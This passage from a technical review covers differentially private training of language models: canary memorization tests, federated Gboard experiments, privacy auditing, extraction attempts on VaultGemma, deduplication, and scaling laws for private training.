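The amount of other data matters more. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, trained on billions of word sequences. A canary that occurred 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, far too low for extraction, and the model showed no sign of having memorized the rarest canaries. To check that models also memorize secrets nobody planted, Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of employees at the energy company Enron, which already contained real credit card and social security numbers. The search recovered three of the ten numbers they tested.

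Researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to codes planted in fine-tuning examples, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

### The same canary under DP-SGD

Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with DP-SGD, again with one canary in the financial news. These are their results for models that shared an optimizer:

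| ε | Error on new text (loss) | Estimated exposure | Extractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| no privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 | yes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 | no |
| 200,000,000 | 1.32 | 3.2 | no |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 | no |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 | no |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 | no |
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 | no |

The theory predicts the last three rows. Ignoring δ, the limit of about 1.44ε bits per record means that training at ε = 5.26 can add at most about 7.6 points of exposure, while extraction needs about 30. Above ε ≈ 21, the guarantee does not rule out full memorization of a nine-digit number.

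In the rows from ε = 89 upward, the model surprisingly didn't memorize the canary, even though the privacy guarantee was too weak to rule it out. At ε = 10⁹ the noise is tiny, so clipping probably prevented much of the memorization, although the experiment didn't separate the effects of clipping and noise. The loss at ε = 10⁹ was only 8% higher than without DP-SGD, compared with 44% higher at ε = 0.65.

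The six private models have an average exposure of 2.2, a little above the 1.4 expected by chance. They may have memorized their canaries slightly, but one canary per model is too few to tell.

### Secrets shared by several users

A canary that occurs in one record tests what the guarantee directly covers. Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, studied secrets that several people share. They worked with the next-word model of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which learns by *federated learning*, in which phones compute updates from their own text and send only the updates to a server. The privacy unit was everything on one user's phone. In each of 2,000 rounds, the system clipped each phone's whole update, averaged the updates of 20,000 phones and added noise.

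Ramaswamy and colleagues created 189 artificial phones with 200 sentences each and spread 27 canaries among them, each made of five random Spanish words. They varied how many phones shared a canary and how many of each phone's sentences it replaced. They then gave the model the first two words of each canary. One test ranked the true ending against two million random ones, and another checked whether a search for the five most likely continuations would find the true ending.

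| Users sharing the canary | Copies per user | Expected occurrences in training | Ranks of the three canaries | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,150 | 637,000; 1.55 million; 1.6 million | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 14 | 16,100 | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 200 | 230,000 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,600 | 281,000; 308,000; 1.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 64,400 | 1; 16; 762 | 1 of 3 |
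| 4 | 200 | 920,000 | 263; 904; 4,900 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 18,400 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 257,600 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 3,680,000 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |

The number of users mattered more than the number of occurrences. A canary that one user repeated 230,000 times ranked not far from random, while one canary with 64,400 occurrences spread over four users ranked first. Clipping explains this, because it caps each user's whole update however often a sentence recurs in that user's data. Raising the number of copies per user from 14 to 200 didn't improve the ranks, which were if anything worse. A single copy among 200 sentences was too small a part of each update to be learned, even when sixteen users had it.

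Protection for single users was strong but perhaps incomplete. One single-user canary ranked 1,600th out of two million, and a rank that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

The design exaggerates the risk in one respect, since the artificial phones took part 10 to 100 times as often as real ones. The experiment was run only once because training took three weeks, and Ramaswamy and colleagues report no comparison with the same model trained without clipping and noise. They also don't claim a particular ε. It would have been 5.36 with four million users sampled uniformly, but the server couldn't verify the number of users or that the sampling was uniform. The guarantee for the artificial phones would have been much weaker, because each joined more than half of the rounds.

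Memorizing a phrase that sixteen users share doesn't violate user-level privacy, because even a strong guarantee for one user can give almost no protection to a group of sixteen. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that a keyboard may need to learn such phrases to serve smaller groups of users well. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that by 2023 Google required DP for all new federated training of Gboard's production language models.

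### Turning attacks into a lower bound on ε

Exposure has no direct translation into ε, so it can't show how close a model comes to the leakage that its guarantee permits. *Privacy auditing* makes that comparison. An auditor trains models with and without a certain record and tries to guess which is which. If the attack says "present" with probability TPR when the record was there, and with probability FPR when it wasn't, then the definition of DP requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

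ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on ε, which can be compared with the upper bound from privacy accounting. If the lower bound is higher, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, compared six attackers of increasing power against models with the same privacy guarantee. The weakest could only query the finished model and use its error on an ordinary image to guess whether that image was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of 4, this attack had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which gave a measured ε of 0.31. The strongest attacker chose the entire dataset, inserted a gradient it had designed and saw every intermediate version of the model, which gave a measured ε of 3.6.

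Part of the gap for the weak attacker is statistical. The ratio of 1.7% to 0.2% would suggest an ε of about 2.1, but with so few successes in 1,000 trials, allowing for sampling error removes most of that estimate. Even a perfect attack could not have shown an ε above 5.6 with that many trials.

The rest of the gap may exist because the proof is too pessimistic or because the attack is too weak. For an attacker with all the powers that the proof assumes, the result of 3.6 out of 4 shows that the proof is at most slightly too pessimistic. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) found that measured values nearly match the proven ones on natural datasets, not just contrived ones, as long as the attacker sees every update. They needed only two training runs, because they used the known shape of Gaussian noise to infer the probability of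 rare outcomes from common ones. The method also exposed bugs in private training code that earlier audits had missed.

So if real attackers face stronger protection than the proof guarantees, they must see or control less than the proof assumes. That is plausible when a company releases only a finished model, but less so in federated learning, where participants receive intermediate models and can send whatever updates they like.

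Later work shows that weak attacks and inefficient audits also account for some of the gap. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) greatly reduced the computation an audit needs. A coin flip decides whether each of many canaries is included in the training data, and the auditor then guesses the result of each flip. Under (ε, 0)-DP, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), so an auditor who gets 900 out of 1,000 right can be 95% confident that ε is at least about 2. On CIFAR-10, with access to every update, this method gave a lower bound of 1.8 on ε, compared with a proven upper bound of 4.

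*Tight Auditing* implies that the true leakage in such a setting is close to the proven value, so the shortfall probably comes mostly from the audit. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) also reports that single-run bounds are valid but seem loose. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) raised these bounds by up to three times in some cases with a stronger membership attack. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tightened them again by keeping the strength of each canary's signal, which earlier methods had reduced to a yes or no.

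This makes the low exposure at ε = 10⁹ less reassuring. That result shows that one kind of attack failed against one small model. Nasr and colleagues argue that developers can't in general rely on such results when choosing a large ε.

### Private fine-tuning of pretrained language models

Most language models trained privately today were first trained on public text without privacy protection. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the similarity between the private data and that public text matters. They used open models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-Neo and OLMo families and drew most of their conclusions from the one-billion-parameter Pythia.

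The books, code and Enron emails used for fine-tuning came from the same sources as the pretraining data, while the chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles differed from it. The main attack compared the fine-tuned model with a "shadow" model that the attacker had trained in the same way on other records from the same dataset. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

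Without privacy, the attack was nearly perfect, with average scores of 1.00 on familiar kinds of text and 0.98 on unfamiliar ones. At ε = 8 it still worked fairly well:

| Fine-tuning method | Data similar to pretraining | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning (train only an added prefix) | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| LoRA (train small added matrices) | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| All parameters | 0.80 | 0.77 |
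| Last layer only | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that private data leak more when they resemble the pretraining data. The averages support this only weakly, because the whole difference comes from prefix tuning. Without it the order reverses, to 0.74 for similar data and 0.76 for different data. Similar data also leaked more under a weaker attack that used the public pretrained model for comparison, but the scores were only 0.55 for similar data and 0.51 for different data.

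Actual overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data made almost no difference. At ε = 8, the main attack scored 0.76 on book passages that were in the pretraining data and 0.77 on passages from the same collection that weren't. These scores concern only what fine-tuning adds. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect anything the model memorized earlier, and most of the methods left nearly all of the memorized pretraining passages in place.

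The scores at ε = 0.1 warrant caution because they are too high to come from permitted leakage alone. If records are chosen for training at random, a guarantee this strict limits the expected AUC to about 0.55, or about 0.60 if the shadow model trained on exactly the records that the target model left out. Yet the average on similar data was 0.64, and one case reached 0.80. The records inside and outside the training set may have differed systematically, the search for the best attack settings may have fit noise, or the private training may have had a bug. Planted canaries in the same benchmark had an exposure of about 1.44 at ε = 0.1, which is the value expected from a model that has not memorized them.

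The fine-tuning method can affect leakage even when ε stays the same. On code at ε = 8, LoRA and full fine-tuning predicted new text equally well, but the attack scored 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning. The audits also measured very different amounts of leakage at the same ε.

### How canaries differ from natural rare text

Carlini and colleagues found that the fixed wording around a canary has little effect on memorization, but the kind of randomness matters. Their character-level model memorized random digits more readily than random words. They recommend very unusual canaries for estimating worst-case memorization and more ordinary ones for the average case. If a model fails to memorize a string of unrelated Spanish words, that is therefore weak evidence about whether it would memorize a rare but grammatical sentence about someone's illness.

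Repeating a canary probably also has a different effect from repeating an obscure fact. Copies of a canary are identical, while documents that mention the same fact usually word it differently, so their gradients are less similar. A private model might then need more documents to learn the fact than copies to learn a canary. But natural text shares grammar, vocabulary and related facts with the rest of the data, so a model may have much less left to learn from it.

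Extraction tests on real training text, such as those Google ran on VaultGemma, avoid this artificiality. But the experimenter doesn't control how often a passage occurs, and may not know how easily a model could have predicted it without training on it.

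## Attempts to extract training text from a privately trained language model

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. It was pretrained entirely with DP, rather than only fine-tuned with it. Anyone can download its weights, so outsiders can try to extract training text from it. Google described it as the largest open model pretrained entirely with DP at the time, and nothing larger seems to have appeared since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on the software behind it, gives VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining.

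### What the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, rather than for each document. Sinha and colleagues split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A report of 10,000 tokens counts as about ten records, each with its own guarantee, while a short email shares a record with the other text in its sequence.

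Each copy of a repeated document also counts as a separate record, so the ε = 2 guarantee covers the removal of one copy while the others stay. Google drew documents from its sources according to their quality, and could draw the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources.

The δ is slightly higher than the usually recommended limit of one divided by the number of sequences. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so that limit is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference probably matters little for a single record, but δ grows quickly with the number of copies of a text.

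### Google's test on random training text

To test for verbatim memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples spread evenly across the training corpora and gave the model 50 tokens from each. They counted a continuation that perfectly matched the next 50 tokens as exact memorization and one that differed by up to 10% as approximate memorization.

The tests detected neither kind of memorization in VaultGemma. All the non-private Gemma models had detectable rates, which fell in newer generations as Google changed the architecture and training recipe. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so those changes can't explain its result. If the samples were independent, finding no memorization in a million of them means that the true rate for text sampled this way is very likely below three in a million.

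The guarantee predicts a result like this for text that occurs once, but ordinary models also rarely memorize such text. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generate a sequence that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. If most of Google's samples were unique, the test mainly covered text that even a non-private model would probably not have memorized.

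### A test on text that occurs often

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose passages that a model was likely to have memorized. The passages came from an existing benchmark based on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Each passage is 100 tokens long and occurs at least five times in the Pile. Its first 50 tokens are always followed by the same 50, which are not repetitive and don't already appear in the first half. The benchmark includes only continuations that a model can produce from some prompt. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained.

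| Model | Exact, one try | Within 10%, one try | Exact, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1B, private) | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma2-2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 passages word for word, 30% fewer than Gemma2-2B. Allowing five tries, with some randomness in the choice of words, raised VaultGemma's rate by 29% and Gemma2-2B's by 25%, so private training gave no extra protection against repeated attempts. When Diwan and colleagues required 75 correct tokens instead of 50, the rates fell to 4.3% for VaultGemma and 7.8% for Gemma2-2B, and the relative difference between them grew from 30% to 45%.

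One of VaultGemma's completions was half of a cryptographic hash from a snippet of code that websites use to load a standard library. A hash looks random, so a model can't guess it from general knowledge of language or code. At least some of the completions must therefore have been memorized, although this one reveals nothing private.

Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts that combined a common first name with a phrase, such as one that introduces an email address. They found personal details in two of the answers that they could match to real people through a web search. They acknowledge that this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization, because they can't check the training data. The 1% rate is also less informative than it looks, because six templates and ten names allow only 60 different prompts, and with the settings they used, the model always gives the same answer to the same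 prompt. The two successes could therefore be one answer counted twice.

### How both results can be true

The results of Google's test and the Pile test are consistent, because Google's test used randomly chosen text and the Pile test used text that occurs often. Together they imply that passages like those in the Pile test were very rare in Google's sample. If the sample had contained just 24 of them, VaultGemma would have had about a 4% chance of failing to complete any, even approximately.

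Fewer than 24 in a million seems low for a mixture of web pages and code, which contain many copied licenses and templates. This may be partly because the benchmark selects for passages that are easy to extract. Google also filtered its data, partly to reduce recitation, and the filtering may have removed some of the most copied text.

Neither result violates the guarantee. For a passage that appears k times, the group privacy formula gives an ε of 2k and a δ of k · e^(2(k−1)) × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows the highest chance of a verbatim completion that these values permit. One column covers a continuation that nobody could guess, such as a long random password, and the other covers a continuation that a model trained without any of the copies would produce one time in a million.

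| Copies | ε | Unguessable continuation | One-in-a-million continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 9 billion | 7 in a million |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 56 million | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 610,000 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 1 in 8,000 | no limit |
| 10 | 20 | 7% | no limit |
| 11 | 22 | 59% | no limit |
| 12 | 24 | no limit | no limit |

Google's own sampling could make at most seven copies of one document. If no other copies exist, a random password in such a document still has meaningful protection, but a slightly predictable sentence has none. At twelve copies, the formula guarantees no protection for anything. The slightly looser version that Ganesh quotes reaches that point at eleven. The true limits for VaultGemma are probably stricter than those in the table, because the formula starts from a single pair of ε and δ, while DP-SGD satisfies a curve of such pairs.

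### Many copies without any extraction

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models actually leak text that has too many copies for the formula to protect. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, each with 1 to 50 copies, then prompted the finished models with the text that came before each one.

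After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 16% of the secrets that had five copies in the training data and 95% of those that had twenty. With DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, four models reproduced none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts. Sampling ten random answers to each prompt didn't recover any either. At these settings, the group privacy formula gives no limit for secrets with four or more copies, so most of the observed protection exceeds what the formula guarantees.

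The noise was important. With clipping alone, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced every secret that had fifty copies, and Gemma-3-1B reproduced 83%, compared with 62% without clipping. Clipping with very little noise may be enough to protect a canary that occurs once, as in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, but the clipped contributions of fifty identical copies still add up.

The private models also learned their tasks less well. In sorting news stories into four topics, VaultGemma was 89% accurate after ordinary fine-tuning and 48% accurate after private fine-tuning. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for both, which may have suited private training badly. A model that has barely learned its task has had little chance to memorize phone numbers, but this can't fully explain why the private models reproduced no secrets, because Gemma-2-2B reproduced none either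 and still reached 83% on the news task with privacy, compared with 90% without.

These results are compatible with VaultGemma's completions of Pile passages, because those passages may have appeared far more than fifty times in its training data and are easier to predict than a phone number. The experiment also shows that private pretraining doesn't protect data that a developer adds later. After fine-tuning without DP, VaultGemma reproduced 46% of the secrets that appeared fifty times.

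### How much of the difference is due to privacy

There are several reasons to doubt that the Pile test shows that private training reduces the memorization of frequent text by 30%.

Nobody outside Google knows how often these passages occur in VaultGemma's training data, so the number of copies in the Pile is only a proxy. A passage with five copies in the Pile could have hundreds in Google's much larger collection of web text, or none if Google's filters removed it. The results therefore can't show how many copies it takes for VaultGemma to memorize a passage.

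Gemma2-2B is also about twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of several sizes on the same data. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 30% more training passages than the one with 774 million. Gemma2-2B completed 43% more than VaultGemma, so size could account for much of the difference. Llama-3.2-1B is closer to VaultGemma in size and scored almost the same as Gemma2-2B, but its developers trained it on different data.

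VaultGemma is also a weaker model, with general performance closer to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. A weaker model correctly completes less text, including text it could have worked out from context. A fairer comparison would use a non-private model of the same size, trained on the same data but stopped when it predicts new text as well as VaultGemma does. Diwan and colleagues don't include one. Private training may still have caused the lower rate, but perhaps by making the model worse at predicting text in general rather than by specifically protecting against memorization.

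### Completing text without having trained on it

A verbatim completion doesn't prove that the exact passage was in the training data. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing passages and starting again:

1. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. There were about 152,000.
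3. They deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a different model of similar size, which completed 74.4% of 1,000 deleted passages.

Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen passages and found near-duplicates of all of them. Many such passages are templates, such as a page about the history of a surname in which only the surname changes. When they deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with the passages, a model trained on the remaining text completed only about 1% of them. Most of the passages it completed were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

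Some of VaultGemma's completions probably have the same explanation. The benchmark excludes repetitive continuations, which should remove the simplest patterns, but templated text can still pass. VaultGemma may have learned such a passage from near-duplicates without training on the exact version in the Pile, though this would still be memorization in a broader sense.

Near-duplicates also weaken the guarantee in practice. Suppose a passage has three exact copies and forty that differ by a word. The limit for three copies still holds, but it's useless because a model trained without those three would probably complete the passage anyway, so the relevant number of copies is closer to 43.

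Information about a text can be spread over records that all look different from it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of a short text, in some cases with every second token replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then complete the original word for word. They conclude that retraining a model without a particular text, which researchers usually treat as the ideal form of unlearning, may not stop the model from generating it.

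### Removing duplicates before training

If repetition weakens the guarantee, one remedy is to remove repeated text before training. Kandpal and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data were considerably more secure against extraction, even without DP. They also found that existing methods for detecting memorized sequences did little better than chance on text that occurred only once in the training data.

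Deduplication can't protect a secret that appears only once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication isn't enough to remove sensitive data such as bank passwords and medical records. DP is strongest for single-copy secrets, so the two methods complement each other. Reducing twelve copies of a passage to one would take VaultGemma's guarantee for that passage from no protection to the full ε = 2.

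Google drew some documents several times for VaultGemma. The stated guarantee would cover a whole document only if a developer drew it once and kept it within one sequence, or treated all of its sequences and repeated draws as a single record.

Near-duplicates are harder to remove. The filter that reduced completions to about 1% in the experiment by Liu and colleagues also deleted 31% of the training tokens, because five-token phrases are common. A milder filter that required ten matching tokens deleted less than 2%, but the model could still complete more of the passages. Two articles that report the same fact in different words aren't duplicates by either standard, so a model can still learn the fact from both.

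## How accuracy changes with scale, batch size and public pretraining

Researchers usually measure a language model's overall quality by its *loss*, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the correct tokens. A loss of 3.73 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.66 corresponds to about 5. Private training raises the loss, but developers with more resources can limit the increase. More data and compute reduce the effect of the added noise, and public pretraining reduces how much the model has to learn from noisy updates.

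### Measuring loss at different noise levels

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a private model's loss before training it. They trained versions of BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Each run lasted up to 128,000 steps, with batches of 1,024 sequences. They repeated the runs at 18 noise-batch ratios, from 1/64 down to about 1/8,000,000, and once without noise.

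McKenna and colleagues did not fix ε in any of these runs. For each combination of ε, dataset size, batch size and number of steps, they used privacy accounting to calculate the noise multiplier, and from that the noise-batch ratio. They then estimated the loss at that ratio by interpolating between the losses they had measured. This let them compare thousands of setups, including ones with batches of several hundred thousand sequences, which they never ran.

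The shortcut assumes that the noise-batch ratio accounts for nearly all of the harm. An averaged update is random because the batch is a random sample and because the algorithm adds noise. In most practical setups, the added noise is much larger than the randomness from sampling, so two setups with the same ratio should learn about equally well, even if their ε values differ.

In a check of this assumption, larger batches did worse when they should have done at least as well. At a ratio of about 1 in 33,000, the smallest model reached a loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. McKenna and colleagues ruled out several explanations but did not find the cause. Results for batches of 2,048 and 8,192 were very similar, so the problem may matter little at the batch sizes that private training needs.

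### Smaller models and larger batches

The compute needed for training is roughly

6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps,

so with a fixed budget, a larger model means smaller batches or fewer steps. Without privacy, halving the batch and doubling the steps makes little difference, as long as the batches aren't very large. The usual advice is to choose a model size that allows about 20 training tokens per parameter.

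Under DP-SGD, every step adds noise to the summed gradients, and a larger batch makes that noise smaller relative to the sum. With fixed compute, a larger model therefore leaves less compute for large batches. McKenna and colleagues found that with a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has around 100 million parameters, compared with around 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, the best setups typically process 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter.

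They also compared three ways to train with 10¹⁹ operations on text from 10 million people: a model of 335 million parameters with batches of 1,295, a model of 41 million with batches of 15,879, and a model of 4.5 million with batches of 283,061. The first is close to the best setup under the non-private rule. The largest model did very badly at most values of ε. A setup chosen with the scaling laws matched the best of the three with a fifth of the compute.

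Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like it does at ε = 1 than like it does without noise.

### VaultGemma's training run

Google planned VaultGemma with a refined version of these laws. Sinha and McKenna report 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614, on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, the run processed

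517,989 × 1,024 × 100,000 ≈ 53 trillion tokens,

or about 4.1 passes over the dataset of 13 trillion. That is some 53,000 tokens per parameter. By the formula above, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a non-private model of around 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens each.

Google also shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens to free compute for larger batches, but this made the privacy unit smaller, so the guarantee covers a shorter stretch of text.

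VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of the prediction, although the original experiments had used models with at most 778 million parameters. Sinha and McKenna judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

### Why raising ε alone brings little

With VaultGemma's settings, a weaker privacy guarantee might not have helped much. By a rough calculation, doubling ε from 2 to 4 would have lowered the noise multiplier from 0.61 to about 0.53 and the noise-batch ratio by about 13%. Doubling the batch size while keeping ε at 2 would have lowered the ratio by about 46%.

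Each sequence had only a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch. This random sampling provided most of the protection, so a small noise multiplier was enough. With even less noise, a single appearance in a batch could expose a sequence, so a higher ε allows only a small reduction in noise.

Larger batches have diminishing returns too. Once each record takes part often enough, the noise multiplier has to rise almost in step with the batch size, and the ratio stops falling. At that point only more data or a higher ε helps. McKenna and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the budgets together. This table gives the lowest loss they predict for each combination of data and ε, with enough compute that adding more would bring little benefit:

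| People in the dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

A developer who trains on text from 10 million people at ε = 4 would get a loss of 2.81. To reach 1.66, the developer could raise ε to 64, which would leave almost no guarantee, or keep ε at 4 and collect text from 100 million people. Either way, the best setup is a model of 330 million parameters trained for 49,000 steps with batches of 880,000, which takes about 115 times as much compute as the original run. Elsewhere in the table, using ten times as much data also lowers the loss about as much as multiplying ε by 16. With a billion people, raising ε from 4 to 64 lowers the loss by only 0.03.

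These figures are probably optimistic for anyone training on a fixed collection of text. With 100 million people, the setup above would use each person's data about 430 times. The experiments made less than one pass over their data, so the predictions are for training in which each person supplies new text at every use. VaultGemma's four passes were much closer to the experimental conditions.

### Starting from a public model

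Few organizations have text from 100 million people, so most fine-tune a publicly pretrained model instead. Such a model has already learned grammar and common facts, or how to recognize shapes and textures in images. The private data are only needed to adjust it. Most of that adjustment is likely to be common to many records, so the model can still learn it despite the noise added during training.

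In 2021, two groups showed that this can work well for language. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn tables of restaurant data into sentences. They scored its output by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written answers on a scale of 0 to 100. The fine-tuned model scored 69.5 without differential privacy, 63.2 at ε = 8 and 61.5 at ε = 3. A model trained from scratch at ε = 8 scored only 24.2.

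Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found similarly small losses in classification. With ε below 2, privacy lowered accuracy by 3.8 points at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 2.1 points at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

Part of the improvement over earlier attempts came from better settings. Li and colleagues found that private fine-tuning needs large batches and high learning rates, whereas ordinary fine-tuning typically uses small batches and low learning rates. Making the fine-tuning task resemble pretraining also helped. To label a review, they had the model fill in a blank after "It is" and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible", instead of training a new classifier. This raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. They also traced some poor results in earlier work to a software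 bug.

Li and colleagues found that larger pretrained models gave better private results, and that updating fewer parameters didn't necessarily help. Many researchers had expected large models to do worst, because the total amount of noise grows with the number of parameters. The finding also seems to contradict the scaling laws, in which small models do better when compute for a larger one has to come out of the batch size. This is probably because the models were already pretrained and fine-tuning takes far less compute, so a larger model can be used without shrinking the batch.

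The change was even larger for images. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) reports that the best private model trained only on ImageNet reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with at least 86.7% without privacy. By pretraining on other images, De, Berrada and colleagues had already reached 83.8% at ε = 0.5 in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022). Later work raised this to 86.8% at ε = 1, using four billion images from the web.

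### Choosing better public data

Better fine-tuning methods now seem to improve language classification only slightly. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) improves on earlier private versions of LoRA by about one point on two standard tasks at ε = 1, and by less at higher ε.

The choice of public data can matter more. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, let the private data determine the mixture:

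1. They trained a small model on each of 16 collections of public-domain and openly licensed text.
2. They used part of the private data, with DP, to learn how much weight each collection should get.
3. They pretrained a model of 355 million parameters on the weighted mixture.
4. They fine-tuned it, again with DP, on the rest of the private data.

No record takes part in both private steps, so the overall guarantee is only as weak as the weaker of the two.

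Chen and colleagues tested this on the Enron emails, with everything one employee wrote as the privacy unit. They report perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. At ε = 1, it was 16.8 with the learned mixture and 19.9 with equal weights. Equal weights still gave 18.2 at ε = 5, so better public data helped more than a fivefold increase in ε. On web pages about mathematics, equal weights gave about 14.0 at ε = 1, 2 and 5, so privacy barely limited accuracy in that test. The learned mixture reached 12.2 at ε = 1. However, the models were small, and private fine-tuning changed only their last layers.

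Researchers are also applying private fine-tuning to new tasks. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) uses it to adapt a code-completion model to private code. Others fine-tune a model to write synthetic text that can replace sensitive documents, but this requires training on the documents, which some data owners can't allow. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead use noisy similarity scores to reward a model for writing text that resembles the private documents, so the model never receives them. They report that this produces more useful synthetic text than an earlier method that only prompts an unmodified model.

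### The dispute over public pretraining

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object that "public" data from the web may be sensitive. A person may have posted their phone number for one purpose, or someone else may have posted it without permission. GPT-2 could complete a real person's phone number that it had learned from online documents. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertised the result as private, the model might still output that number. The guarantee would be correct, because it covers only the fine-tuning data, but it would do little to reassure the person affected. Tramèr and colleagues worry that such cases could erode trust in DP where it does protect all the data, as in a census.

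They also argue that the benchmarks exaggerate the value of pretraining. Every class in CIFAR-10 also occurs in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet can recognize cats and airplanes before private training begins. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without using the CIFAR-10 training set, which amounts to ε = 0. Hospital scans and other sensitive data may have no such counterpart on the web.

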